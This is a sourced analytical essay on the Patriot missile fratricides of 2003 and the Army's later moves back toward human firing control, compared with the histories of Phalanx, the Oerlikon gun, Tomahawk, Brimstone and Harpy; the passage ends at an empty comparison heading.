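Army Patriot units in Iraq worked under the operational control of the Air Force. After the F/A-18 loss, according to Hawley, the Air Force denied them any authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This was drastic because self-defence is normally exempt from such limits. It also directly addressed the earlier failure, since the battery that killed the Tornado's crew had fired in permitted self-defence.

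Hawley judges that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Army's figures support him. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the FROG-7, a short-range missile in Iraq's arsenal. By Bertuccelli's rough timings, a crew needs 50 to 100 seconds between detection and launch, even without consulting anyone. That leaves at most about 40 seconds to reach a distant headquarters, explain the track and get an answer, and the slowest crews would have no time left to ask.

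Poor communications made this even harder. Echo lost contact even with its own battalion the day after the shootdown. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists, among other improvements, satellite radio to connect battalions with the headquarters that held identification and engagement authority. This suggests the wartime links were not good enough.

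A narrower rule, requiring permission only for shots at aircraft, would not have protected White. Echo's display showed a ballistic missile, so the crew would have treated the track as exempt. The Air Force could have adopted that rule and barely weakened the defence, because no Iraqi aircraft were flying. But as long as the software could label an aircraft as a missile, the Air Force could not reliably protect its pilots without also restricting the defence against missiles.

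According to Trench Art, commanders responded to the F/A-18 loss with a different restriction, barring crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. They also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The article draws on *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, and quotes Lambeth on other points, but it gives no source, date or issuing command for the ban.

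Both restrictions may have existed, since one concerns the console setting and the other concerns permission. Enforcing the Air Force's decision would have required something like a ban on automatic mode or launchers on standby. The reported ban may also be an imprecise description of the standby arrangement, because automatic mode is a setting of the software, not the launchers. Hawley's version is better supported. He names the service that acted and the scope of its action, and he discussed the accidents with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. However, he was writing 14 years later, and no published order confirms his account.

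The date of the withdrawal is also uncertain. If Riggs's sources were right that Echo still had authority to fire the day after the shootdown, commanders had not yet withdrawn it, or the order had not reached a battery that was out of contact. Early reports conflicted over whether friendly or Iraqi fire had brought down the F/A-18, according to CBS News, and this may have delayed a decision.

A few days' difference matters for judging what harm the restriction did. Hawley writes that Patriot fired no more missiles during the war and that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. But on 7 April an Iraqi missile hit a brigade headquarters of the 3rd Infantry Division south of Baghdad. It killed two soldiers and two journalists and wounded 17 soldiers, Lowery (2003) reported for the Army's news service in *TOC back up after Iraqi missile hit*. The Toledo Blade (2003) reported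 that the missile was later identified as a FROG-7, the type with the 90-second limit.

Patriot batteries had been protecting that division five days earlier. No public source establishes whether one covered the headquarters on 7 April, whether its crew saw the missile, or whether the Air Force's restriction was in force by then. The Army counted at least 23 Iraqi missiles in the war, including 14 that Patriot did not engage. It listed four of those as out of range and one as exploding soon after launch, but did not explain the other nine. If the missile of 7 April was among those nine, and a crew was waiting for permission to fire, the restriction may have led to four deaths, one more than Patriot's two mistakes had caused.

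## Did the Army's later reforms of Patriot last?

Some of the reforms lasted. The extra checks on firing that the services added after 2003 were still in place in 2017, when Hawley published the last detailed public account of them. The effort to make Patriot crews more expert mostly failed, and Pentagon testers were still criticizing the training in 2018.

### What the reviewers asked for

Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, commissioned the Defense Science Board's review in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. The full report is classified, but Hawley quotes two unclassified recommendations. One is that Patriot should "migrate to more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", with operators aware of engagements and in control of them. The other is to train crews on confusing scenarios, including surprises they haven't been briefed on.

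In its public summary, the Defense Science Board described Patriot's automatic operation as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board expected later wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time, and it recommended more operator control for those wars too. The board did not explain in the summary how crews would keep that control during heavy attacks, when it thought automation was necessary.

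The Army's own study, the Patriot Vigilance project, began in 2004 with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss. Vane wanted to know how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job that, Hawley recalls, he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also wanted an explanation of how the air defence branch had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. Hawley and colleagues from the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

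The team answered with a causal model that starts years before the war:

1. Designers automated what they could and left the crew whatever remained, without checking whether people could do it. The team called this "undisciplined automation".
2. The known misclassification fault stayed partly uncorrected, while Patriot's reputation from 1991 made people trust it more.
3. Training concentrated on routine drills, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.
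4. The result was automation bias.

In October 2004, the team recommended that the Army rework Patriot's automation, crew roles and chain of command until soldiers really made the firing decisions. The team also recommended developing much more expert crews, because a soldier who does not understand the display can only accept what it shows.

The board and the laboratory largely agreed, but both relied on the same military investigations, so their agreement is weaker support for the causal model than it seems. Two accidents are also too few to test the model. But if the model was right, new software would not stop the errors unless the crews changed as well, and the Army could check that.

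### Moving the decision out of the van

The Army's most ambitious organisational change was the Fire Coordination Center, a larger team inside the battalion command post. It was inspired by the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where the crew runs the ship's air defence. If it worked, this team would decide when to fire, instead of the small crews in the battery and battalion vans. The air defence branch was implicitly accepting that "two people inside a van", a phrase Hawley quotes, could no longer do the job.

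The centre had to give its staff a better picture of the sky quickly enough for a missile engagement. The events of 2003 gave some reason to doubt that it could. The battalion had given the order that set off the missile launch against the F/A-18, so moving the decision there would help only if its staff knew more than they had that night. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its battalion.

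The centre does not seem to have replaced the van. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014), a study for the Army, still described the battery's control station and the battalion van as the places where soldiers assess and prioritise threats. A decade later, a manager at Northrop Grumman, which makes the successor to Patriot's command system, said in TWZ's *How The Army Will Use Its Super Integrated Air Defense System* that a standard Patriot battery could not operate if it lost its control station. The centre may have survived as an extra layer of supervision, but this is unclear from public sources.

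A smaller change to the controls addressed the 2003 failure more directly. After the war, some units kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic engagements, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), though this arrangement had failed to protect the F/A-18. The Army then added a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents, so crews could keep their launchers ready without giving up the decision to fire.

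Semi-automatic mode already required the crew's consent to fire, so Weapon Safe's added benefit is not obvious. Hawley has written elsewhere that ballistic missile engagements need more computer support than semi-automatic mode gives. Weapon Safe probably lets crews keep that support and still approve the shot. Because it is a design change, it should last longer than a commander's order, but no public source shows whether crews can switch it off or how many units use it.

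### The PDB-6 test

The Army first had a good chance to check the reforms in an operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. The test ran from the summer of 2006 to early 2007 and included the Fire Coordination Center. Hawley's team evaluated how well the soldiers and equipment worked together.

Before the test began, the soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the standard it was supposed to produce. The training put too little emphasis on running an air battle, the focus of the test, and crews got poor feedback on their mistakes.

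During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 recurred, as did the conditions that cause them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. These were test events, not real shootdowns. Hawley calls them "still all-too-frequent" but gives no count, so nobody outside the Army can tell whether the error rate had fallen since 2003. Even so, the result fits the causal model, because the software was new and the crews were still poorly prepared.

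The poor preparation also made the test less useful. When an undertrained crew makes a mistake, evaluators cannot tell whether the crew, the software or the command arrangements caused it. Test staff rewrote some events to get around the crews' weaknesses, which probably made the results look better than they should have.

Equipment also limited the trial. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* that the Army had only one of the simulators it needed and so could test only one battery at a time, a serious gap because the centre on trial was meant to control several. DOT&E did find that Patriot's ability to work with other air defence systems had improved markedly since 2002. This counts in the Army's favour, since isolation had contributed to the loss of the Tornado. DOT&E also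 found that parts of PDB-6 demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise that the problems would be fixed later. In its request for release, the Army mostly ignored the findings about crews and training.

One reason was that Army rules treated faulty equipment and faulty training differently. If a test shows that equipment does not work, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan's progress. No equivalent rule covered training. The evaluator could tell the Army's training and operational commands about the problem, but judged that it had no authority to make them fix it. An officer could therefore follow every step of the release process without fixing the crews' problems.

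### The training problem continues

The Army tried to improve training. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which experts coach trainees through hard cases and give them detailed feedback. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit took part, and the team judged the results good. Afterwards, units could get the kind of stand-alone training equipment used in the course, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

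The Army's personnel policy made things worse. Research that Hawley cites suggests that a soldier needs several years of full-time work just to become competent at a job of this kind, but the Army routinely reassigned people sooner. A better training course would have had a limited effect if its graduates soon left the console.

Later tests kept finding problems with operator training. After testing PDB-6.5 from November 2009 to July 2010, DOT&E concluded that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. At the PDB-7 test, DOT&E again judged training inadequate for complex engagements. Many of the unit's experienced operators had transferred to deploying units before that test. DOT&E repeated the judgement after the PDB-8 test, which ended in November 2017, and noted that it had also applied to the previous three tests. A year later DOT&E added that PDB-8 had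 new problems with how well the system suited its operators. The Army still used the test data to support fielding PDB-8.

That decision may have been right. DOT&E also found that PDB-8 was at least as effective as PDB-7, and keeping the older version would not have produced better crews. But the Army had by then released software several times without fixing the same training problem, so the promise to fix it later had lost most of its credibility.

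Two outside studies support the testers. Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, found that Patriot's training had not kept up with its technical upgrades, although they drew partly on Hawley's work. Cobb and colleagues observed that the Air Defense School still taught by traditional methods, which break a job into separate tasks. The head of the school had asked for their study because of concern that this approach did not suit highly automated systems. In March 2014, almost ten years after the Patriot Vigilance briefing, the school approved a new way of analysing what crews needed to learn, but the new training still had to be designed.

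The Army also left gaps in its testing. In 2005 DOT&E recommended testing Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types, the closest peacetime equivalent to the skies over Iraq. The recommendation was still open in its report for 2017. DOT&E also wanted a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for when an Army crew shot it down and killed two airmen. The Army scheduled one for December 2007, but according to DOT&E it later deferred such a test to 2021 because it had no suitable target. A flight test mainly checks whether Patriot can destroy the missile, so it might not have revealed whether the computer could tell one from an aircraft. Still, the Army went many years without checking its models against the way such a missile really behaves.

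The Army did upgrade the equipment with PDB-8, which included changes to reduce false tracks and improve IFF. Development tests showed that an upgrade can also bring back an old weakness. Patriot did not always classify targets properly, and a fault in the new IFF software made IFF worse than in PDB-7. The Army rewrote the software to correct the fault before the operational test. The next version, PDB-8.1, was due for a user test in June 2021, but DOT&E reported that the pandemic had delayed it to a projected March 2022.

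### Hawley's assessment in 2017

Hawley thought the most important change since 2003 was that the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong. By 2017 crews' training included incidents like the two shootdowns, and instructors showed them how to query the computer to confirm or reject its label for a track. The Army had also increased supervision of the decision to fire.

The Air Force also kept its control. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire in April 2003 and still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots 14 years later. This is the longest-lasting restriction on Patriot in the public record. It is hard to know how much it restricted crews in practice, because the air defence commander can delegate the authority. A commander could keep the restriction in peacetime and loosen it with a secret order when an attack seemed likely.

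Hawley, however, reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened training. Most of the changes were additions to older courses, and crews still left their jobs before becoming truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

The Army had taught its crews to doubt the computer but had not given most of them the experience to know when to doubt it. Such a crew may question a correct label and let a missile through, or accept a false label because it cannot find a reason to reject it. A scripted test is unlikely to reveal either weakness.

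The Army also never settled what human control of Patriot should mean. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a decision to shoot or hold fire should result from "conscious problem solving and discernment", not from simply accepting the computer's recommendation. Weapon Safe alone cannot guarantee such reasoning. The Army apparently did not adopt this definition, since the official requirement for "positive human control" was still undefined in 2017.

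Hawley, who had argued for many of the reforms, is the main source for both the reforms and their failure. DOT&E's own tests over a decade support his account of training. There is no comparable public check on what he says about Weapon Safe, the added supervision and the Air Force's continued authority. But he had little reason to exaggerate the Army's progress, so his account of these improvements is fairly believable.

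### The successor command system

The Army is replacing Patriot's command equipment with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects different types of radars and launchers to one network. Soldiers see a single picture of the sky built from all the connected radars, and can pair a launcher with a radar that was not designed for it. A battery on this network should be much less isolated than the one that shot down the Tornado.

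IBCS has had a slow start. It failed its first user test in 2016, according to Army Times' *Latest variant of Patriot missile misfired in major test of command system* (2020), and went through another in 2020. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* reports that the Army split the main operational test of 2022 into two phases because of known software faults. The final assessment is classified.

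In the 2022 design, soldiers in an Engagement Operations Center "monitor and direct" the engagement of targets. The centre is a truck-mounted shelter with two workstations, and it can connect to as many as ten more workstations in a tent, TWZ reports. The tent lets more people work from a shared picture, which achieves much of what the Fire Coordination Center was supposed to do. Until soldiers set up the tent, though, two of them may still be fighting from the truck.

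Having more seats does not determine who approves a shot, and "monitor and direct" could describe either a crew that consents to each engagement or one that watches the computer and steps in if necessary. In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), a technical director in the Army's IBCS office, writes that the network can send targeting data to weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". The passage concerns a prototype that links air defence with strikes on enemy launchers, so it may not describe how crews use Patriot today, but it does suggest that the Army wants to keep both options.

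The shared picture can also prevent some errors and spread others. If one radar shows a missile and three others do not, soldiers have a good reason to hold fire. But if the software mislabels a real aircraft, everyone on the network may see the same mistake and have no separate picture to check it against.

### The case that the reforms worked

Defenders of Patriot can point out that no American battery is publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft between the 2003 invasion and 2022, even though batteries spent much of that time in the Middle East. On this view, the Army learned not to trust the computer too much, and the poor test results mattered less than what crews did in the field.

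Some defenders of Patriot thought from the start that critics exaggerated the problem. In 2005 a Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's findings confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. That is a weak defence, because the board was criticising the design. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a better argument. He said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war, and he hoped modifications could solve the problem without changes to battle planning that would slow future operations. Coyle, the former Pentagon test chief, replied in effect that operators could probably have more say in firing without adding much time.

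The clean record would be strong evidence if crews had often fired in conditions like those of 2003. They did not. American batteries rarely fired at all in those years, and hardly ever with friendly aircraft all around them. Suppose that nothing had improved, and that each engagement in such conditions still had a 2 in 11 chance of hitting a friend. The chance of getting through n engagements without a mistake would be:

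(9 ÷ 11)ⁿ

An unchanged system would have a 55% chance of a clean record over three engagements, 37% over five and 13% over ten. The chance would fall below 5% after about 15 engagements.

Counting flights gives the defenders a stronger case. At the 2003 rate of one shootdown per 20,500 flights, about 61,000 flights without a loss would be equally hard to explain by luck, and friendly aircraft almost certainly flew near Patriot batteries more often than that. But the 2003 rate comes from crews who expected missiles at any moment and had permission to fire. A battery guarding a quiet base while the Air Force holds the authority to fire is much less likely to shoot at anything. The record is therefore decent evidence that Patriot had become safe for friendly aircraft in quiet periods, but poor evidence about crews under attack, who faced a much harder test in the fighting of 2025 and 2026.

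The errors recurred in the operational tests, which came closer to wartime conditions. These tests may overstate the danger, because the crews were not always typical. DOT&E repeatedly asked the Army to use test units with a realistic mix of skill, and the PDB-7 unit had lost many of its best operators. But the Army routinely moved experienced people out of ordinary Patriot units too, so crews as weak as those in the tests may have been fairly common.

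## Which other weapons were moved back toward human control?

Militaries have restricted or modified several other weapons that can pick their own targets, but none of the five cases below matches Patriot, whose accidents led to a restriction that lasted more than a decade. After accidents with two guns, the ship-based Phalanx and the land-based Oerlikon, officials stopped live firing or took the guns out of use for a time, but no public source shows that they reduced the automation. The changes to the anti-ship Tomahawk, Britain's Brimstone and Israel's Harpy were more substantial, but the published reasons for them are doubts about telling targets apart or a wish to hit more kinds of target, not accidents.

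### Phalanx and the destroyer Yugiri

Many warships carry Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with its own radar and computer, to shoot down missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. A missile that close is only seconds away, so Phalanx can find, track and fire at a target without a person approving the shot.

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx guns about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, during a multinational exercise. A US Navy A-6 attack aircraft towed a six-foot radar-reflecting target past the ship at 700 feet. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew was supposed to identify the aircraft first, then find and shoot at the target. Instead the gun, which fired 50 rounds a second, hit the aircraft. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

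A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). Japan's naval chief later ruled that out and blamed the crew (Aviation Week, *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*). The Japanese inquiry concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake. Both men were to face discipline (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

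A person therefore ordered this shot, but Phalanx does its own tracking and aiming, so it is not entirely clear who chose the target. The officer probably ordered the gun to fire while its radar was still following the aircraft. This is an inference, because the reported findings do not include which mode the gun was in.

The length of the tow cable affects how much blame the officer deserves, and the two governments gave very different figures. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the aircraft flew 2.5 miles in about 23 seconds and 100 metres in little more than half a second. If the American figure is right, the officer only had to wait for the aircraft to get clear, and the inquiry's focus on a premature order makes more sense. A 100-metre cable would have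 made the exercise dangerous whatever the officer did, since a tiny error in timing or tracking would have put the aircraft in the line of fire.

American and Japanese officials halted the ships' use of live ammunition until the investigation was over. The inquiry reported on 23 October, so if they kept to that plan, the halt lasted less than five months. It was a response to the accident, but it covered live ammunition in general and was not aimed at automation. The previous November, a Japanese fighter pilot had shot down another Japanese fighter in an exercise, with no automatic gun involved. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either navy restricted Phalanx's automatic mode afterwards.

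Phalanx later got infrared and video cameras that point where the gun points. The War Zone notes that a crew can use them to check visually whether a target is friendly. The cameras also let the gun engage targets on the water, and no source connects them with the A-6. They give the crew information but no veto. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still lists Phalanx among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

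### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla

The South African accident was much deadlier. On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. A fire-control computer can aim this gun, so reporters quickly suspected the software.

Early press reports described a robot out of control. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) reported that a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells around the firing position until its magazine was empty, while an officer tried to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame.

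Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament a different account four days after the accident, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north. It was these soldiers' first day using live ammunition in the exercise. Technicians had just repaired one of the guns when it fired a burst lasting an eighth of a second.

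The two accounts are incompatible. According to the press report, the gun had a 250-round magazine, and firing 250 shells in an eighth of a second would require a rate of 2,000 a second, about 27 times the top rate of Phalanx. The official version is much easier to believe. It also explains how so short a burst could hit so many people, since a gun that swings sideways points along the line of guns and their crews.

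A military board of inquiry reported in January 2008 that a part had broken where the lever for selecting hand or motor drive met the gearbox that turns the gun sideways (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same kind of pin had failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. ITWeb reported that the board and the police both ruled out software and negligence as causes.

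The reported findings explain why the gun could turn towards people but not why it fired. This is a serious gap, because a broken pin alone doesn't make a gun fire. The repair may have left the gun ready to fire, or someone may have touched the wrong control, but both explanations are guesses. The findings do rule out the popular version of the story, in which a computer chose to shoot at soldiers.

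According to Semono, the army took the guns out of use until the inquiry was complete. The board recommended inspecting and maintaining them before anyone trained with them again, and training without live ammunition. It also wanted the weapon redesigned for safer handling and retested before the army accepted it back. The exact dates are unclear. In late December the soldiers' union was still demanding that the military "temporarily withdraw all such weaponry from active duty", according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). Either some of the guns were still in use or the union also meant similar weapons.

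The army kept the gun. It later ordered spares and accessories for the same model in a contract worth about $447,000, Army Technology reported.

Officials took the guns out of use because of the accident, which was a rollback only in the narrow sense that it ended the guns' firing authority for a while. The board had diagnosed a mechanical fault, and its lasting recommendations were repairs. None of the reported measures required a person to approve a shot that the gun could previously have fired without approval. Because the investigators concluded that the accident was not a mistake by an automated weapon, it is poor evidence about how armies respond to such mistakes, though it is good evidence that an army will quickly stop using a dangerous gun.

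### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's Tomahawk, best known for hitting buildings, first entered service as an anti-ship missile. The Navy deployed it on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, and it could carry a 1,000-pound warhead several hundred miles, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

A crew launched the anti-ship Tomahawk in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance short of the ship's expected position, the missile began to fly a winding search pattern. A passive receiver scanned for the enemy's radar signals, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship once it had detected one, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, class the missile as a loitering weapon, launched into an area to search for a type of target. They put such weapons in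 the small group that leaves people "out of the loop", because nobody can watch the weapon select a target and intervene.

The missile had to search because its target moved. If a crew knows exactly where a ship is at the moment of launch, the area in which the ship could be when the missile arrives is:

π × (ship speed × distance ÷ missile speed)²

A Tomahawk flies at about 500 knots, so it takes half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In that time, a ship making 30 knots can go 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 707 square nautical miles. For the Navy's smaller Harpoon anti-ship missile, which has a range of 70 nautical miles, the area is only 55 square nautical miles, assuming a similar speed.

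Suppose there is one other large ship for every 100 square miles of sea. Harpoon's area would contain an average of about half a ship besides the target, and Tomahawk's about seven, so a Tomahawk seeker that picked a ship at random would pick the target one time in eight. The real missile should have done better, at least against a warship with its radar switched on, and a crew could shrink the area if it knew the target's course. But the number of other ships in the area grows with the square of the distance the missile flies, so Tomahawk's long range made it hard to trust.

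Both published reasons for the withdrawal concern this problem. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the fleet at the time could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away. Navy officials told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had reduced the missile's role because it was poorly suited to coastal waters crowded with warships and other vessels (*Cruise Missiles*, 1995). The Navy had bought it to attack Soviet battle groups in the open ocean, where a large ship near the expected position was much more likely to be the intended target. Neither source mentions an accident.

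Doubts about the mission probably also mattered. Congress's auditors had already warned in GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile and that the threat was relatively low. By the mid-1990s the Soviet fleet was no longer the main worry, and the land-attack Tomahawk had done well against Iraq. New land-attack Tomahawks cost about $1.2 million each, so it made sense to reuse the bodies of anti-ship missiles that the Navy had little use for. The Navy planned to rebuild these along with older land-attack missiles.

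Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, calls the arguments for withdrawal "ill-conceived". He points out that the missile could still have reached much further than Harpoon, even if the Navy could not aim it at its full range. He adds that a war with the Soviet Union could have involved fighting in the crowded Mediterranean and Baltic anyway. The first objection is strong, because a commander could have limited the missile to shorter shots or emptier waters. The second is weaker, because a navy might accept a risk to neutral ships in a world war that it would not accept in a small coastal operation, and after 1991 the Navy was mostly planning for small operations of that kind.

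The Navy kept Harpoon but gave up the anti-ship Tomahawk's long search, although both missiles used the same type of radar seeker. This fits Scharre and Horowitz's view that a loitering weapon may be no more sophisticated than an ordinary homing missile. They distinguish the two by how long they fly and how much ground they cover, because a missile that can barely search is useless unless a person has already picked a target.

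The withdrawal ended a form of automatic target selection, but it gave no operator a new decision to make. The Navy had not given up on the function, either. According to GAO, while the Navy was planning to rebuild the old missiles, it was also considering a new Tomahawk that could attack both ships and land targets. That version did not enter service as an anti-ship weapon. The Navy later tried again with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. Filipoff expected it in the fleet in 2022, and DOT&E's report for 2021 described it as still in development.

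People may have more control over the new anti-ship Tomahawk than they had over the old one. It builds on newer land-attack Tomahawks, which a crew can retarget in flight by satellite link. But the same upgrades could also reduce human control. Defense Industry Daily describes interest in Tomahawks that acquire targets on their own, even when the targets have moved.

Scharre and Horowitz mention three other American weapons of this kind. The United States retired one, a sea mine that released a homing torpedo, and never deployed the other two, which were experimental loitering weapons, one for attacking tanks and one for attacking radars. They don't give reasons, and the list is as consistent with ordinary budget cuts as with military unease about such weapons.

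### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British missile that fast jets fire at armoured vehicles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted it for a war against thousands of Soviet tanks advancing west, in which a pilot guiding one missile at a time would be far too slow. By the time it entered service, on 31 March 2005 according to CSIS, British aircraft were fighting insurgents in Iraq.

The original Brimstone missile found targets by sweeping the ground ahead with a narrow radar beam, and its software classified what the radar detected. Slides from the Precision Strike Association (2006) annual review list the settings for an attack, including the target's position, where to start and stop searching, and when to self-destruct. A crew could therefore limit the search area, but the software selected the vehicle to attack.

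The Brimstone missile's radar guidance was close to useless in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. New rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, which a crew could not do with a fire-and-forget missile.

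In 2007 the RAF asked for an urgent upgrade. Engineers added a laser seeker to the missile's nose and left the radar in place. With this seeker, someone points a laser at the chosen target and the missile homes in on the reflected light. That person can see the target throughout and can move the beam if a civilian car drives up.

The head of the RAF confirmed the upgrade in June 2008, saying it would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". FlightGlobal reported that it would reduce the risk of targeting errors and of harm to bystanders. Both descriptions are fair, because the rules had made the missile nearly unusable and adding a person's judgement also allowed the RAF to fire it.

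No accident seems to have prompted the changes to Brimstone. The RAF first used the radar-guided salvo in combat in 2011, three years after the laser version entered service, so it had no combat mistakes in that mode to react to. It put people in control because it could foresee the mistakes. Of the five cases, Brimstone is probably the clearest example of a real increase in human control, since the laser let a person choose the exact vehicle, a choice the original missile left to software.

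The RAF used Brimstone's autonomous mode again as soon as it had a suitable target. In Libya in 2011, NATO found a large concentration of government armoured vehicles near Sebha, and RAF Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones at it in one salvo. The missiles used their radars to home in on separate vehicles. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definitions, this still counts as human selection because people had chosen that specific group of vehicles. But no one chose which missile would hit which vehicle or checked each vehicle before impact.

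It is hard to judge how well the salvo worked. Defense Media Network reports a 98% success rate for the more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya, but that figure includes laser-guided shots, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the autonomous mode alone. After the salvo, observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning, about one for every three missiles fired. They thought more vehicles were probably destroyed or badly damaged, and the assessment was still under way.

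MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2025) still lists a fire-and-forget mode for hitting several targets at once, along with a laser mode for stationary targets and a combined laser and radar mode for fast-moving targets among clutter. The upgrade has lasted since 2008, but the rules of engagement, not the upgrade, kept the autonomous mode out of use. A government can change those rules for the next war without modifying the missile.

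### Harpy and Harop

Israel's Harpy attacks air defence radars. Soldiers launch it from the ground towards an area they have chosen, without knowing which radar it will attack. It circles there until it detects radar signals that match its criteria, then dives on the source. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A conventional radar-seeking missile, which a pilot fires at a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes.

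Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harpy, later worked on a version with a camera and a data link. FlightGlobal reported that troops on the ground would be able to send a "squadron" of Harpys into an area, give them updates and allocate targets among them. Similarly, the operator of the larger Harop watches video over a satellite link, picks a target during a flight of up to six hours, and can call off the attack, according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* and IAI's *HAROP Brochure* (2025).

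A Harpy crew decides where and when to send the weapon, while a Harop operator also chooses the target after looking at it.

The best documented reason for the change is that it lets the weapon attack more kinds of target. A Harpy homes in on radar signals, so a crew that suspects an attack can leave it with nothing to follow by switching the radar off. With a camera, an operator can still find the radar, or a suspected missile site that never transmitted, as Airforce Technology explains. A person is also much more useful for this task, because a parked truck with an antenna may look like many other trucks, while radar signals are fairly distinctive. IAI advertises the operator's role as a way of "avoiding collateral damage", but it does so in a 2025 sales brochure, published long after the design decision. No source mentions an accident with a Harpy.

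Radar signals show that a radar is operating, but not necessarily whose it is. In 2003, an American pilot mistook a friendly Patriot battery's radar for an enemy's and fired a radar-seeking missile at it. If a Harpy detected the same signals, no person would check the target before it attacked.

Sources disagree about how much of the Harpy's automation the Harop retains. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), the Harop replaces both the Harpy's autonomous guidance and its radar-homing sensor. Airforce Technology, however, lists radar homing as one of the Harop's two guidance modes. The maker's brochure fits The Aviationist's account better, since it describes attacks under human control and lists only a camera seeker. If Airforce Technology is right, a Harop might still be able to attack a radar much as a Harpy does.

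The Harop did not replace the Harpy. In 2025 IAI was still selling an updated Harpy, which IAI's *HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) describes as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI also sells the smaller Mini Harpy, which combines the Harpy's radar homing with the Harop's camera and operator control, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI offers the Mini Harpy with a person in control or with fully autonomous operation "as an option".

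The wider market did move towards human control. The scholarly report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* finds that manufacturers advertise most loitering weapons, unlike the earlier Harpy, as having a person who authorises each strike, watches it over a data link and can call it off. Advertising is not evidence of how troops use the weapons when the link fails or the operator has several screens to watch. The Harpy also stayed on sale, so armies could get weapons with more human control without giving up the autonomous one, which is not a rollback by the definition used for Patriot.

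### Comparing the cases

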